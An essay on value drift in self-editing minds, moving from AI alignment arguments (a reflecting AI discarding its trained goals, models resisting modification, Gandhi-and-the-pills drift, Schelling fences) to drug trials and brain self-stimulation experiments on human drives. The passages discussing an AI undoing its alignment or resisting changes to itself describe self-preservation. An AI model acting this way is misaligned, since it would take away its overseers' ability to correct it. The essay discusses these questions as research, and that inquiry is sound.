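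Whether this answers the reply depends on what controls the system's behaviour. In an online discussion, Lopez describes the "persona selection model", on which a language model produces text by running its ability to predict people in reverse, and so speaks as some character. On this model, later training selects the character closest to a helpful assistant. Lopez doubts that this account is complete and suspects that the later training does something much stranger.

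If the picture is roughly right, and the character's reasoning decides which edits the system makes, then the character's fondness for curiosity could protect its curiosity, even though the underlying network is only predicting. If there is instead an "actress" with aims of her own, the character's fondness would have no more influence on the edits than Hamlet's grief has on what an actor does after the play. The example of Alice shows only that predicting a feeling does not require having it, not that any such actress exists. Experiments on how models respond when someone is about to change them give more direct evidence on this question than the comparison does.

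Even an AI that inherited all human attitudes would need some way to decide which drives to keep, because people disagree about their drives. In their writing, people have praised curiosity and warned against prying, and they have both condemned and defended jealousy.

Developers could also try to build humanlike drives into an AI deliberately. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* concerns a hypothetical AI that works like a brain. It argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too. Nobody yet knows what code would produce the right motivations, and the motivations would also have to survive the AI's reflection. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a reflecting AI might undo all such progress in an afternoon if it decided it preferred other goals.

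In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes worries about alien motivations seriously but finds them less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. He argues that developers need not build systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. For an AI without such goals, it would matter less if calculation replaced its curiosity.

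### Gandhi and the pills

In all of these arguments, the mind compares itself with a single changed version. A mind that edits itself repeatedly faces a different problem, because each edit may change the standard by which it judges the next. Yudkowsky and Soares describe drug addiction as, in a sense, a spiral of this kind. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2012), gives an example in which every step is voluntary.

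In one thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he does not want people to die. But suppose someone offers him a million dollars for a pill that reduces his reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He then receives the same offer again. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop, but after five pills he minds losing a little more pacifism slightly less. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous than he already is, he keeps taking pills until he becomes the murderer he first refused to become.

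Alexander counts each pill as one percentage point of the original reluctance, so a hundred pills remove all of it. If each pill instead removes 1 per cent of whatever remains, the fraction left after n pills is 0.99ⁿ. This falls more slowly, but it still falls a long way:

| Pills taken | Money received | Reluctance left, counting points | Reluctance left, compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | 95% | 95.1% |
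| 50 | $50 million | 50% | 60.5% |
| 69 | $69 million | 31% | 50.0% |
| 100 | $100 million | 0% | 36.6% |
| 230 | $230 million | 0% | 9.9% |

If each pill removes 1% of Gandhi's remaining reluctance to kill, that reluctance halves every 69 pills and never quite reaches zero. He could still become dangerous if too little remains to stop him when he has a reason to kill. Each version of Gandhi accepts the next version, but the first would not have accepted the last. By the usual definition this is value drift, even though nobody deceived or forced him.

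The proofs of goal preservation do not rule this out, because they assume that nobody pays the agent to change. But a Gandhi who can foresee his later choices, as the realistic agent can, could refuse the first pill, though Alexander finds it odd to turn down a nearly free million dollars. He could also take five pills if he found a way to make himself stop there.

Alexander's remedy is the "Schelling fence". A *Schelling point* is an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line, and the fence is a credible commitment not to cross it. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he did not trust his own virtue, he could leave the things he treasured most with a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. The Gandhi with 95 per cent of his reluctance would want to move the fence to 90 per cent, but he would have to break his oath or lose those things to do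 so.

The size of the penalty matters because Gandhi can lose his possessions only once. If they are worth $2 million to him, they will outweigh the payment for the sixth pill but not the combined payments for the sixth, seventh and eighth. The fence also works only while he still cares about his possessions or his oaths. The pills don't change those concerns, but an editable mind could weaken them first and then cross the fence with nothing to deter it. It would need a commitment that it could not edit, such as giving up its permission to change certain parameters.

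Pettigrew discusses similar remedies for ordinary temptation. Someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media, but knows she will want thirty once she logs on, can install an app that logs her off. He points out that the app removes an option her later self would have chosen, which many philosophers think reduces that self's autonomy. Her temptation passes within half an hour, and she is glad of the app, but Gandhi's change is permanent, so the later Gandhi will never be glad of the fence. Pettigrew also considers a stricter policy of choosing the best plan by one's present preferences and following it to the letter. He objects that someone who adopted a plan for her whole life could never rationally act on a new preference. A fence strong enough to prevent all drift would therefore lock in a mind's present motivations.

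### Drift in a whole society

Some writers on AI safety fear that the same process could cause an entire society to lose its values, even if its AI systems did exactly what people wanted. Human values are partly inherited and partly cultural. The cultural part varies, but the inherited part is much the same everywhere and currently limits how far culture can go. Genetic engineering, drugs and brain-computer interfaces could change the inherited part, and people would pass some of those changes on to their children. A fashionable temperament could then become hereditary instead of fading with the fashion.

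An AI that served people's current wishes would help them change their motivations as they wanted, then serve the people they had become, who might want further changes. A majority could approve every step after careful thought, and the result might still horrify the people who began the process. People might instead correct a few traits that fit badly with modern life and then stop. Those who fear the more extreme outcome see no strong reason to expect people to stop there, but they also reject freezing today's values, because that would preserve present mistakes.

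One objection to this picture is that people's real values do not change. On this view, people hold *terminal* values for their own sake and *instrumental* values because they serve the terminal ones. Learning new facts should alter only the instrumental ones. Someone who stops despising a group after meeting its members always cared about human happiness, and has only corrected a mistake about who could be happy. If so, an AI could safely preserve everyone's terminal values and let the rest change.

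Ammann considers a similar objection, that what looks like a change in values may only be a change in beliefs. Someone who likes chocolates and believes a yellow box contains some will want the box. If she finds it empty, she will stop wanting it but still like chocolates. Ammann accepts that some changes are like this but doubts that all of them are. She gives the example of a child who finds violence atrocious. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a powerful state can keep the peace. Even if the adult's view was hidden in the child all along, nobody could have used the hidden value to predict which view would emerge. Ammann treats a change in values as genuine if it could have gone another way.

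Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same distinction between terminal and instrumental values, but agree that it is untidy in humans. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* describes someone who drives to a shop only to buy groceries, grows attached to the route after a hundred trips, and misses it after moving to another city. The objection is therefore better as advice than as a description. A perfectly consistent agent might have no reason to let its terminal values change, but an AI that tried to preserve people's terminal values would first have to decide whether the drive to the shop was one of them.

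### Alternatives to judging by present values

If a mind's present values can approve a long series of small changes that leads somewhere terrible, perhaps they should not be the only test. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how people's values develop. She judges a change by how it comes about, whatever the new values are. In her example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Both end up with the same taste, but only Daniel directed the process and could have stopped it at any time. A third person, who comes to love jazz through videos that a recommendation system keeps showing them, falls somewhere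 in between.

Ammann's standard explains why some ways of influencing people are unacceptable even if those people later approve of them. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. When the parent learns of this, he is glad, because he now loves the child more than anything. His approval does not make the government's methods acceptable.

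Ammann's self-determination test works less well for Gandhi. He chooses each pill freely and could stop at any time, so by this test he looks more like Daniel than Elsa. But he loses the wish to stop, even though no one interferes. Some good changes, such as adopting a child, also should not be interrupted halfway. Ammann regards self-determination as only a starting point for an account of legitimacy.

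Pettigrew's own proposal treats a life as a series of selves with different preferences, and suggests that the deciding self use a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. Suppose, as an invented example, that a childless man values adopting a child at 3 and staying childless at 6, and knows that as a parent he would value his new life at 9. If only his present self counts, he should not adopt. If his present and later selves count equally, adopting scores (3 + 9)/2 = 6 and staying childless also scores 6, since his preferences would not change without a child. Giving the later self more weight than the present one favours adoption.

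The same rule can help Gandhi if it gives some weight to his past self's values. Suppose the Gandhi who has taken five pills values taking a sixth, including the payment, at +0.5, and the original Gandhi values it at −2. The present Gandhi would accept if he considered only his current values. If the original Gandhi's values have more than a fifth of the weight, the average is negative and he refuses.

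Giving weight to future selves can instead favour changing your motivations. If your present life is worth 7 to you, and life as a maker of titanium cubes is worth 0 to you now but would be worth 10 after the alien's pill, the rule favours taking the pill once your future self has more than 70 per cent of the weight. Giving the future self all the weight would repeat the mistake of the hedonistic agent, which switches to whatever goal it will find easiest to satisfy, while giving the present self all the weight would reduce the rule to the titanium-cube reasoning. Pettigrew leaves open how much weight each self should get, and whether some selves deserve more than others. The rule also needs a common scale for comparing how much different selves care, and an obsessive self might score very highly on it.

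People already face a version of this question when they care for relatives with dementia. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether those who decide for someone in the later stages should consider what used to matter to her or follow her current perspective. Giving weight to both seems reasonable, but the carer still has to decide which counts for more when they conflict.

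## What drug trials show about how firmly biology fixes drives

Arguments about editable minds usually assume that the body keeps human drives stable. Researchers can test this in drug trials by seeing whether a weakened drive returns after people stop taking the drug.

### Heritability and the stability of adult values

Psychologists often estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. *Heritability* is the proportion of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. The simplest estimate of it is twice the gap between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If scores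 on an anxiety questionnaire had a correlation of 0.46 for identical twins and 0.24 for fraternal twins, the estimate would be 2 × (0.46 − 0.24) = 0.44, or 44 per cent. Twin studies of personality traits usually give estimates of around 40 to 50 per cent. Estimates for values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, vary more widely.

Heritability concerns what makes people differ from one another, not how firmly biology fixes a drive in one person. A heritable trait may still be easy to change. Hunger is among the drives that biology fixes most firmly, yet genes explain little about why some people have it and others don't, because almost everyone does.

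Many studies that follow the same people over time use a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which asks people how important aims such as security, pleasure, achievement and helping others are to them. Over a few years, the correlation between people's earlier and later answers is usually about 0.5 to 0.8. At 0.7, the earlier answers account for about half of the variation in the later ones (0.7² = 0.49), and part of the rest is measurement error. According to *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans*, researchers normally regard values and personality as relatively stable throughout adulthood.

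Biology also changes what people value. Someone who has not eaten all day may care more about dinner than about the promotion she was thinking about that morning. On Schwartz's questionnaire, older adults tend to give more weight to tradition and security than younger adults do, and less to excitement and personal success. Some of this difference reflects when people were born, but ageing also changes their health, hormones and energy. Adult values may therefore be stable partly because the body changes slowly.

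### Appetite and weight

The best evidence about what happens when people stop taking a drug concerns semaglutide, which imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In the STEP 1 trial, 1,961 adults took weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks. Most had obesity, none had diabetes, and all received regular counselling on diet and exercise. Participants lost an estimated 14.9 per cent of their weight on semaglutide and 2.4 per cent on the placebo.

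In *Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide*, Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2022) followed 327 of the trial's participants for a year after the injections and counselling ended. Several of the researchers worked for Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug. The follow-up included only people who had completed the treatment, and those on semaglutide had lost 17.3 per cent of their weight, more than the trial average. A year later they had regained 11.6 percentage points, or two-thirds of the loss. Their average weight fell from 105.6 kilograms to 87.5, then rose to 99.0. The placebo group had lost 2.0 per cent and regained almost all of it.

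The counselling stopped at the same time as the drug, so losing the counselling might explain some of the regain. Another trial, STEP 4, helps to separate the two because everyone's counselling continued. All the participants took semaglutide for 20 weeks, and then the researchers randomly switched some of them to a placebo. According to *Weight Regain After Liraglutide, Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Interruption*, participants lost 10.6 per cent of their weight in the first 20 weeks. By week 68, those who stayed on the drug had lost a further 7.9 per cent and those who switched had gained 6.9 per cent, so weight returned even with counselling.

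*Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, a systematic review, reports that lost weight does not return at once or to the same extent in everyone. In the STEP 1 follow-up, 48 per cent of those who had taken semaglutide still weighed at least 5 per cent less than at the start, compared with 23 per cent of the placebo group. People who had lost a fifth or more of their weight regained it fastest but were still 12.1 per cent below their starting weight after a year. Those who had lost less than 5 per cent on the drug ended up 4.2 per cent above their starting weight.

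The regain was slowing by the end of the year, but Wilding and colleagues could not tell whether weight was levelling off below its old value or just taking longer to return to it. The treatment had moved the anchor only in the first case. Blood pressure had returned to where it started, while some other measures, such as blood fats, were still somewhat better than before treatment.

Wilding and colleagues measured weight but not appetite, so their data cannot show whether people regained weight because they were hungrier, because their lighter bodies used less energy, or because they went back to old habits. The researchers also did not ask whether anything else participants cared about had changed. Someone who no longer thinks about food all afternoon might become more interested in her work or her friends, but data on weight and blood pressure would not show this.

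### How the body restores a drive

A *set point* is a level that the body acts to restore, much as a thermostat restores a room's temperature. Fat cells release the hormone leptin roughly in proportion to the fat they store. When someone loses fat, her leptin falls, and her brain responds by making her hungrier and reducing the energy her body uses. Wilding and colleagues mention such compensating changes as a reason people find it hard to keep weight off.

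Some researchers doubt that the body stores a target weight. They think weight settles wherever eating and energy use balance, given the food available and the person's way of life. The trials cannot distinguish between these explanations, because participants who stopped the drug were still living in the same surroundings. If the second explanation is right, part of what looks like biology holding weight in place is the effect of people's surroundings.

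The body can also counteract a drug directly. *Tolerance* means that a drug has less effect with repeated use, for example because brain cells reduce the number of receptors it acts on or because the liver breaks it down faster. *Rebound* happens when such adjustments outlast the drug, so that the drive returns stronger than before. Regular coffee drinkers experience both. Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that makes people sleepy, and the brain responds by becoming more sensitive to adenosine. The same cup then has less effect, and drinkers feel unusually tired on a morning without coffee.

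A simple formula connects tolerance and rebound. Let s be the usual strength of a drive, d the amount the drug takes off, and c the body's compensation. While someone takes the drug, the drive's strength is s − d + c. Just after they stop, it is s + c, and it returns to s as the compensation fades. In the invented example below, s is 10 and d is 4.

| What the body does | Before | First week on the drug | After months on the drug | Just after stopping | A year after stopping |
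|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compensate | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Builds up compensation of 3 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Adopts a new normal level of 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The drive returns to 10 in the top two rows, so its anchor works in both. The anchor has moved only in the bottom row, which also describes what happens after an edit to a program if nobody reverses the edit.

Semaglutide seems to keep its effect on weight for longer than caffeine keeps its effect on alertness, since people who stayed on it in the STEP 4 trial kept losing weight. The body does adapt to some of its effects, such as nausea, which usually passes. After people stopped taking it, their average weight rose towards its original level but not above it. Their appetite might still have risen above its original level for a while, because people who are gaining weight must be eating more than their bodies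 use.

### Craving for alcohol

Many people would rather not crave alcohol, and semaglutide appears to weaken that craving as well. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks, at doses well below the usual dose for weight loss. Participants rated their craving each week on a scale from 0 to 30, starting from an average of 12. Craving was lower on semaglutide, and the researchers classed the difference as medium. The semaglutide group also drank less on the days they drank, but they drank on as many days as the placebo group.

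Hendershot and colleagues also offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory, once before treatment and once after eight weeks. They could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as much as they liked within a safe limit. Among the 25 people with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less and had lower breath alcohol levels. But the drug did not make people delay their first drink for longer, or make them more likely to refuse it. It seems to have affected how much people wanted to drink after they started more than whether they wanted to drink at all.

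The trial excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to cut down, so the drug weakened craving in people who had agreed to take it but were not trying to drink less. In Frankfurt's terms, it could change a first-order desire without help from a second-order one. Hendershot and colleagues did not report whether participants welcomed the change, so some may have resembled Frankfurt's willing addict, who would have wanted the craving back.

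Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied 108 people recruited in Denmark who had both alcohol use disorder and obesity and wanted help. For 26 weeks, participants took either semaglutide, at up to the full weight-loss dose, or a placebo, and could attend up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, they drank heavily on an average of 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 points on the placebo. After adjusting for how much each person drank at the start, the estimated difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. Ratings of craving fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on the placebo.

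NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), a press release from the US health agency that employs two of the researchers, reports the first of these figures as a 41.1 per cent reduction, which understates the change. Participants initially drank heavily on 57 per cent of days, so a fall of 41 percentage points cut their heavy-drinking days by more than 70 per cent. The placebo group's heavy-drinking days fell by nearly half, so therapy, attention and the decision to seek help probably caused much of the drop in both groups.

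Researchers do not yet know how semaglutide reduces drinking. In *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, Singh and Das (2026) consider whether the drug might make alcohol less appealing by acting on the brain's response to reward, make people too full or too sick to drink, or work through weight loss. Klausen and colleagues found that participants on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking by more. But only three lost less than 2.5 kilograms, so the researchers could not show whether the drug works without weight loss. Nausea affected 57 per cent of the semaglutide group and 7 per cent of the placebo group, but the researchers think it is unlikely to explain the reduction in drinking because it was mostly temporary.

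The explanation matters because a person who is too full to drink may still have the drive to drink. Some evidence suggests an effect in the brain. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, exenatide, an older drug of the same type, did not reduce heavy drinking overall, but it did reduce the response of reward-related brain areas to alcohol cues. *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that semaglutide tablets reduced craving and heavy drinking in a trial in Colorado. Singh and Das add that the tablets did not significantly reduce the trial's main measure, craving in response to alcohol cues in a laboratory.

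None of these trials shows whether craving returned after treatment. Hendershot and colleagues stopped observing participants in week 10, a week after the last dose. Klausen and colleagues telephoned theirs five weeks after the trial to check on safety, but collected no data on later drinking (AJMC, 2026). Singh and Das conclude that no randomised trial has shown a lasting benefit after people stop taking such drugs. The weight studies suggest that craving would return. But the therapy in the Danish trial covered ways to handle craving and avoid relapse, so some participants may have learned habits that would last longer than the drug.

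Evidence that semaglutide weakens other drives is mixed. Among the 13 smokers in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on the placebo. Among the 31 smokers in the Danish trial by Klausen and colleagues, semaglutide made no clear difference to smoking. The Danish team also asked about quality of life. Participants on semaglutide reported slightly better psychological health than the placebo group, but no better quality of life overall. These questions were the closest either team came to asking about participants' wider concerns.

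### Drugs that create a drive

Some drugs create or strengthen a drive. Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation. Dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, help patients move more easily, but some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes such behaviour as typically a result of treatment with dopamine drugs.

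The evidence comes mainly from surveys, including a large one by Weintraub and colleagues (2010) that linked these behaviours to dopamine agonists. In a later European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease reported at least one such behaviour. Binge eating was the most common, at 23.2 per cent, while 4.2 per cent reported pathological gambling. All the behaviours were more common among people taking dopamine agonists than among those who had never taken them. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports pathological gambling in 1.7 to 6.1 per cent of Parkinson's patients and 0.9 to 2.5 per cent of the general public.

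Surveys cannot prove that the drugs cause the behaviour, because doctors do not prescribe them at random. Doctors tend to prefer dopamine agonists for younger patients, and people who develop Parkinson's disease young are more prone to compulsive gambling. Comparing patients with healthy people, as in the 14 studies pooled in *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Molde, Moussavi and colleagues, 2018), does not isolate the drugs' effect either, because the disease itself might be responsible.

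In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking dopamine agonists than among those still taking them. Doctors often take patients off these drugs because of compulsive behaviour, so former users probably include many people who once had the problem. Their lower rates therefore suggest that the new drive usually fades without the drug, although a survey at one point in time cannot follow the same person before and after stopping.

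This restoration differs from weight regain because the drug had added a drive, and once the drug was gone, the person's motivation returned to something like its earlier state. The risk of acquiring such a drive is higher for people who scored high on impulsiveness and novelty seeking, or who had a personal or family history of drug or alcohol abuse. The drug may therefore amplify tendencies that a person already has.

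It is less clear whether patients' values change along with the drive. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* notes that Parkinson's patients have a reputation for being industrious, cautious and inflexible, which makes gambling look out of character. A patient who hates his gambling would be much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, with his values intact and a new drive working against them. But caution may itself be partly an effect of low dopamine. If so, neither the caution nor the gambling simply reflects the patient's character before the disease.

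### Neuroticism and moral judgement

Hunger and craving are directed at particular things, but some drugs affect more general traits. One such trait is *neuroticism*, a tendency to feel anxiety, sadness and other unpleasant emotions, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. Tang and colleagues (2009) compared paroxetine, an antidepressant that raises levels of the chemical messenger serotonin, with a placebo in people with depression. According to the summary in *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, paroxetine appeared to affect neuroticism and extraversion separately from its effect on depression.

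Depressed people score higher on neuroticism while they are ill, so a drug that lifts their depression will lower their scores even if their underlying personality stays the same. According to *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than a placebo over eight weeks when researchers adjusted for three measures of psychological symptoms at once. In effect, paroxetine patients scored lower on neuroticism than placebo patients whose symptoms had improved as much.

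This adjustment is imperfect because two patients with the same score on a symptom questionnaire may not be equally depressed. If the patients on paroxetine had recovered more than the questionnaires showed, some of the apparent change in neuroticism would really be recovery from depression.

*Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* avoids this problem by testing a similar antidepressant in healthy relatives of people with depression. It found no major direct effect on neuroticism. This weakens the case for a general effect on personality, though not conclusively, because none of the participants had high neuroticism to begin with and there was less to reduce.

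Neither result shows whether neuroticism rises again after treatment. An eight-week comparison ends while patients are still taking the drug. Later scores would also be hard to interpret, because some patients become depressed again after stopping, and their neuroticism might rise only because the illness has returned.

Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave people citalopram, another antidepressant that acts on serotonin, and asked them to judge moral dilemmas. In the best known of these, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a bystander off a footbridge into its path. *Normal Human Variation* reports that people who had taken citalopram were less likely to approve of directly killing or harming one person to save a greater number.

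One possible explanation is that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something bad to happen. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes how rats with depleted serotonin became insensitive to punishment. In people, a modest reduction in serotonin removed the usual tendency to hesitate when an action might have unpleasant results. If harming someone is unpleasant to imagine, more serotonin might make people more reluctant to do it. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) studied this aversion in real decisions in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. They had previously found that most people are more averse to causing pain to others than to themselves. The 2015 study found that serotonin and dopamine had different effects on how people weigh harm.

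This result doesn't show whether the drug changed anyone's values. A person on citalopram might come to think it matters more that we do not harm people with our own hands, or her values might stay the same while the thought of pushing someone became more upsetting. She would give the same answer in either case. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking her later, without the drug, which of her answers she stands by. Crockett and colleagues (2010) tested a single dose, so their experiment could not show whether moral judgements stay shifted in the many patients who take such drugs for months.

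*Normal Human Variation* also discusses the philosopher John Harris, who doubts that drugs can improve moral behaviour. He and Sarah Chan argue that education, parental influence, example and moral reasoning are more reliable. The citalopram result is compatible with his doubts, because it does not depend on the new judgements being better. It suggests only that moral judgement is more sensitive to brain chemistry than most people would assume from their experience of reasoning about it.

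### Openness after psilocybin

Most drugs in these trials are known to work only while people take them. Psilocybin, the active substance in hallucinogenic mushrooms, may be an exception. The body eliminates it within about a day, so any change months later must come from something else, such as a lasting change in the brain or the experience itself.

MacLean and colleagues (2011) studied openness, a personality trait that includes imagination, curiosity and willingness to reconsider one's values. Fifty-two healthy people who had never taken a psychedelic had up to four sessions with varying doses of psilocybin. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* reports that their openness was above its starting level one to two months later and still above it at 14 months. *MDLSD*, a plan for a trial of very small LSD doses, notes that in one study the increase lasted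 more than a year in people who had a mystical experience.

That result suggests that the experience matters, but researchers cannot assign people to have a mystical experience, and people who have one might already be more likely to become open to new ideas. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* also points out that the 14-month result came from pooling two trials with different dosing schedules, and that the change was not statistically significant in the original trial on its own.

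Later studies have produced mixed results:

- A study of healthy volunteers without a placebo group found higher openness after six months.
- A placebo-controlled trial by the same group found no significant change in openness after one month, only an increase in conscientiousness.
- *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* reports higher openness and extraversion, and lower neuroticism, after three months in people with treatment-resistant depression. There was no placebo group.
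- *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* reports that after six weeks, openness had risen by 0.23 in depressed patients who received psilocybin and by 0.28 in those who received escitalopram.

Openness rose at least as much in patients who took escitalopram, without a full course of psychedelic treatment, as in those who took psilocybin. Recovery from depression, or the care patients received during the trial, might therefore raise openness whichever drug they took. Neuroticism fell more after psilocybin than after escitalopram, by 0.63 compared with 0.38, but without a placebo group the trial cannot show how much each drug contributed.

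Older studies of LSD offer little evidence that one dose permanently changes personality. In a ten-year follow-up of 247 people, only the 23 per cent who went on to use LSD again showed positive changes. People who liked the drug's effects may have been more likely to take it again, so repeated use may not have caused the changes. A controlled study of 16 healthy people found no personality change after a year.

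Even if the effect of psilocybin does last, it may not be evidence that biology fixes drives only weakly. Experiences can change people without drugs, as parenthood does and meditation aims to. Psilocybin may make a powerful experience more likely, in which case the change would be closer to learning than to a direct edit. Greater openness could also make later changes easier, because open people are readier to revise their other values.

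### Coarse doses and self-reported change

A drug usually reaches every part of the body that has the right receptors. Libido-lowering drugs act as broadly as semaglutide, although electrical stimulation of the brain can target a smaller area. Drug trials therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if someone could change one desire and leave everything else alone. A more precise method might change a value that a drug did not, and when a drug does change a value, the cause may be a side effect, such as tiredness or nausea, that a precise edit would avoid.

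The participants are also unrepresentative. Klausen and colleagues enrolled 108 of the 302 people they considered, excluding those with severe mental disorders or most other addictions, and 94 per cent of those enrolled were White. The STEP 1 follow-up excluded everyone who had stopped treatment early, perhaps including those who disliked its effects. Anyone who stopped because they missed their old appetite would be especially relevant to whether humans endorse their drives.

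Side effects can also reveal who is receiving the drug. In the Danish trial, participants wore blindfolds and headphones while nurses gave the injections, in case the click of the injection pen gave the drug away. But the nurses couldn't hide the nausea. Five people in the placebo group left the trial after getting a prescription for semaglutide. Someone who guesses that she is on the drug may expect fewer cravings and therefore report fewer.

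In Klausen and colleagues' semaglutide trial, the placebo group reported drinking about 1,026 grams less alcohol per 30 days than before, a fall of nearly half. Yet their average level of phosphatidyl ethanol, a substance that forms in the blood when people drink, did not change, while it fell substantially in the semaglutide group. A liver enzyme that tends to rise with heavy drinking fell somewhat in the placebo group, so their reports were probably not entirely wrong. They may have understated how much they were still drinking, either to please the researchers or because they remembered poorly.

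No blood test could check reports about values in the same way. A drug might also change the standard by which people judge themselves. Someone who has become less anxious may say she cares less about safety, even if she would take the same precautions as before. Researchers could compare reports with behaviour, for example by offering real choices about money, risk or helping others, as Crockett and colleagues did with decisions about pain.

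Researchers could also ask participants to complete Schwartz's questionnaire before the first dose and say which of their values they would be sorry to lose. Asking the same questions during treatment, and again some months after it ended, would show whether their values changed with the drive and whether they came back with it. Researchers could then judge any change by the standards participants held when they agreed to take the drug.

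## What people choose when they can change their own drives

Electrical stimulation through electrodes in the brain comes closer than most drugs to giving people a switch for their own motivations, because most of its effects fade once the current stops. In a few experiments, subjects have controlled the current themselves. More often, a doctor sets it and the patient decides whether to accept the result.

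### Rats that stimulated themselves

The psychologist James Olds discovered by chance that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was giving a rat quarter-second pulses of current when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let rats control the current. The rats kept pressing a lever that only gave them a brief pulse in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

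The effect of brain stimulation depended on where the electrode was. In one early experiment, researchers placed 76 electrodes across the midbrain and forebrain of rats. The rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of these points and avoided stimulation at 11. Stimulation at the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

These results counted against a theory that psychologists then took seriously. It held that a reward is whatever relieves a need, as food relieves hunger. Olds pointed out that a laboratory rat will work to turn on the current even though it has never gone without anything.

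The rats behaved much like the hedonistic agent in the formal models, which switches to whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. But a rat presumably has no opinion about which desires it ought to have, which makes it a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. It also could not know, before its first press, how the lever would affect its interest in everything else. The experiment shows how strongly the lever can control behaviour, but not whether someone who understood its effects would want to be controlled that way.

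### Heath's patient

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, tried something similar with people. According to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000), the research began in 1950, lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients. Heath started with patients who had schizophrenia. The New York Review of Books reports that he suspected they could not regulate their behaviour because they could not feel pleasure, and he hoped that electrical current in the brain's septal region would let them feel it.

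*Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes a 24-year-old gay man, known as B-19, with temporal lobe epilepsy and a long history of suicidal depression. Stimulation made him euphoric, relaxed, confident and sexually motivated, and Moan and Heath used these responses to try to arouse him towards women. During one three-hour session, he stimulated himself about 1,500 times. *Robert Heath*, a web page about the experiments, quotes Moan and Heath as writing that he "had to be disconnected, despite his vigorous protests".

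The patient's protests are weak evidence that he endorsed the drive, because he made them while the current was affecting what he wanted. A drinker who demands another round at closing time may be glad the next morning that the bar refused. The number of presses also doesn't measure pleasure. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an earlier paper on two other patients, Heath concluded that people will stimulate some regions of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than enjoyment.

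The experiment was also unethical. Moan and Heath treated a man's homosexuality as something to correct. Their patient was severely ill and depended on the people experimenting on him, so it is hard to see any consent he gave as free. The Independent reports that Heath also tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades. Professional and popular accounts of the Tulane research were almost all favourable for nearly twenty years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s.

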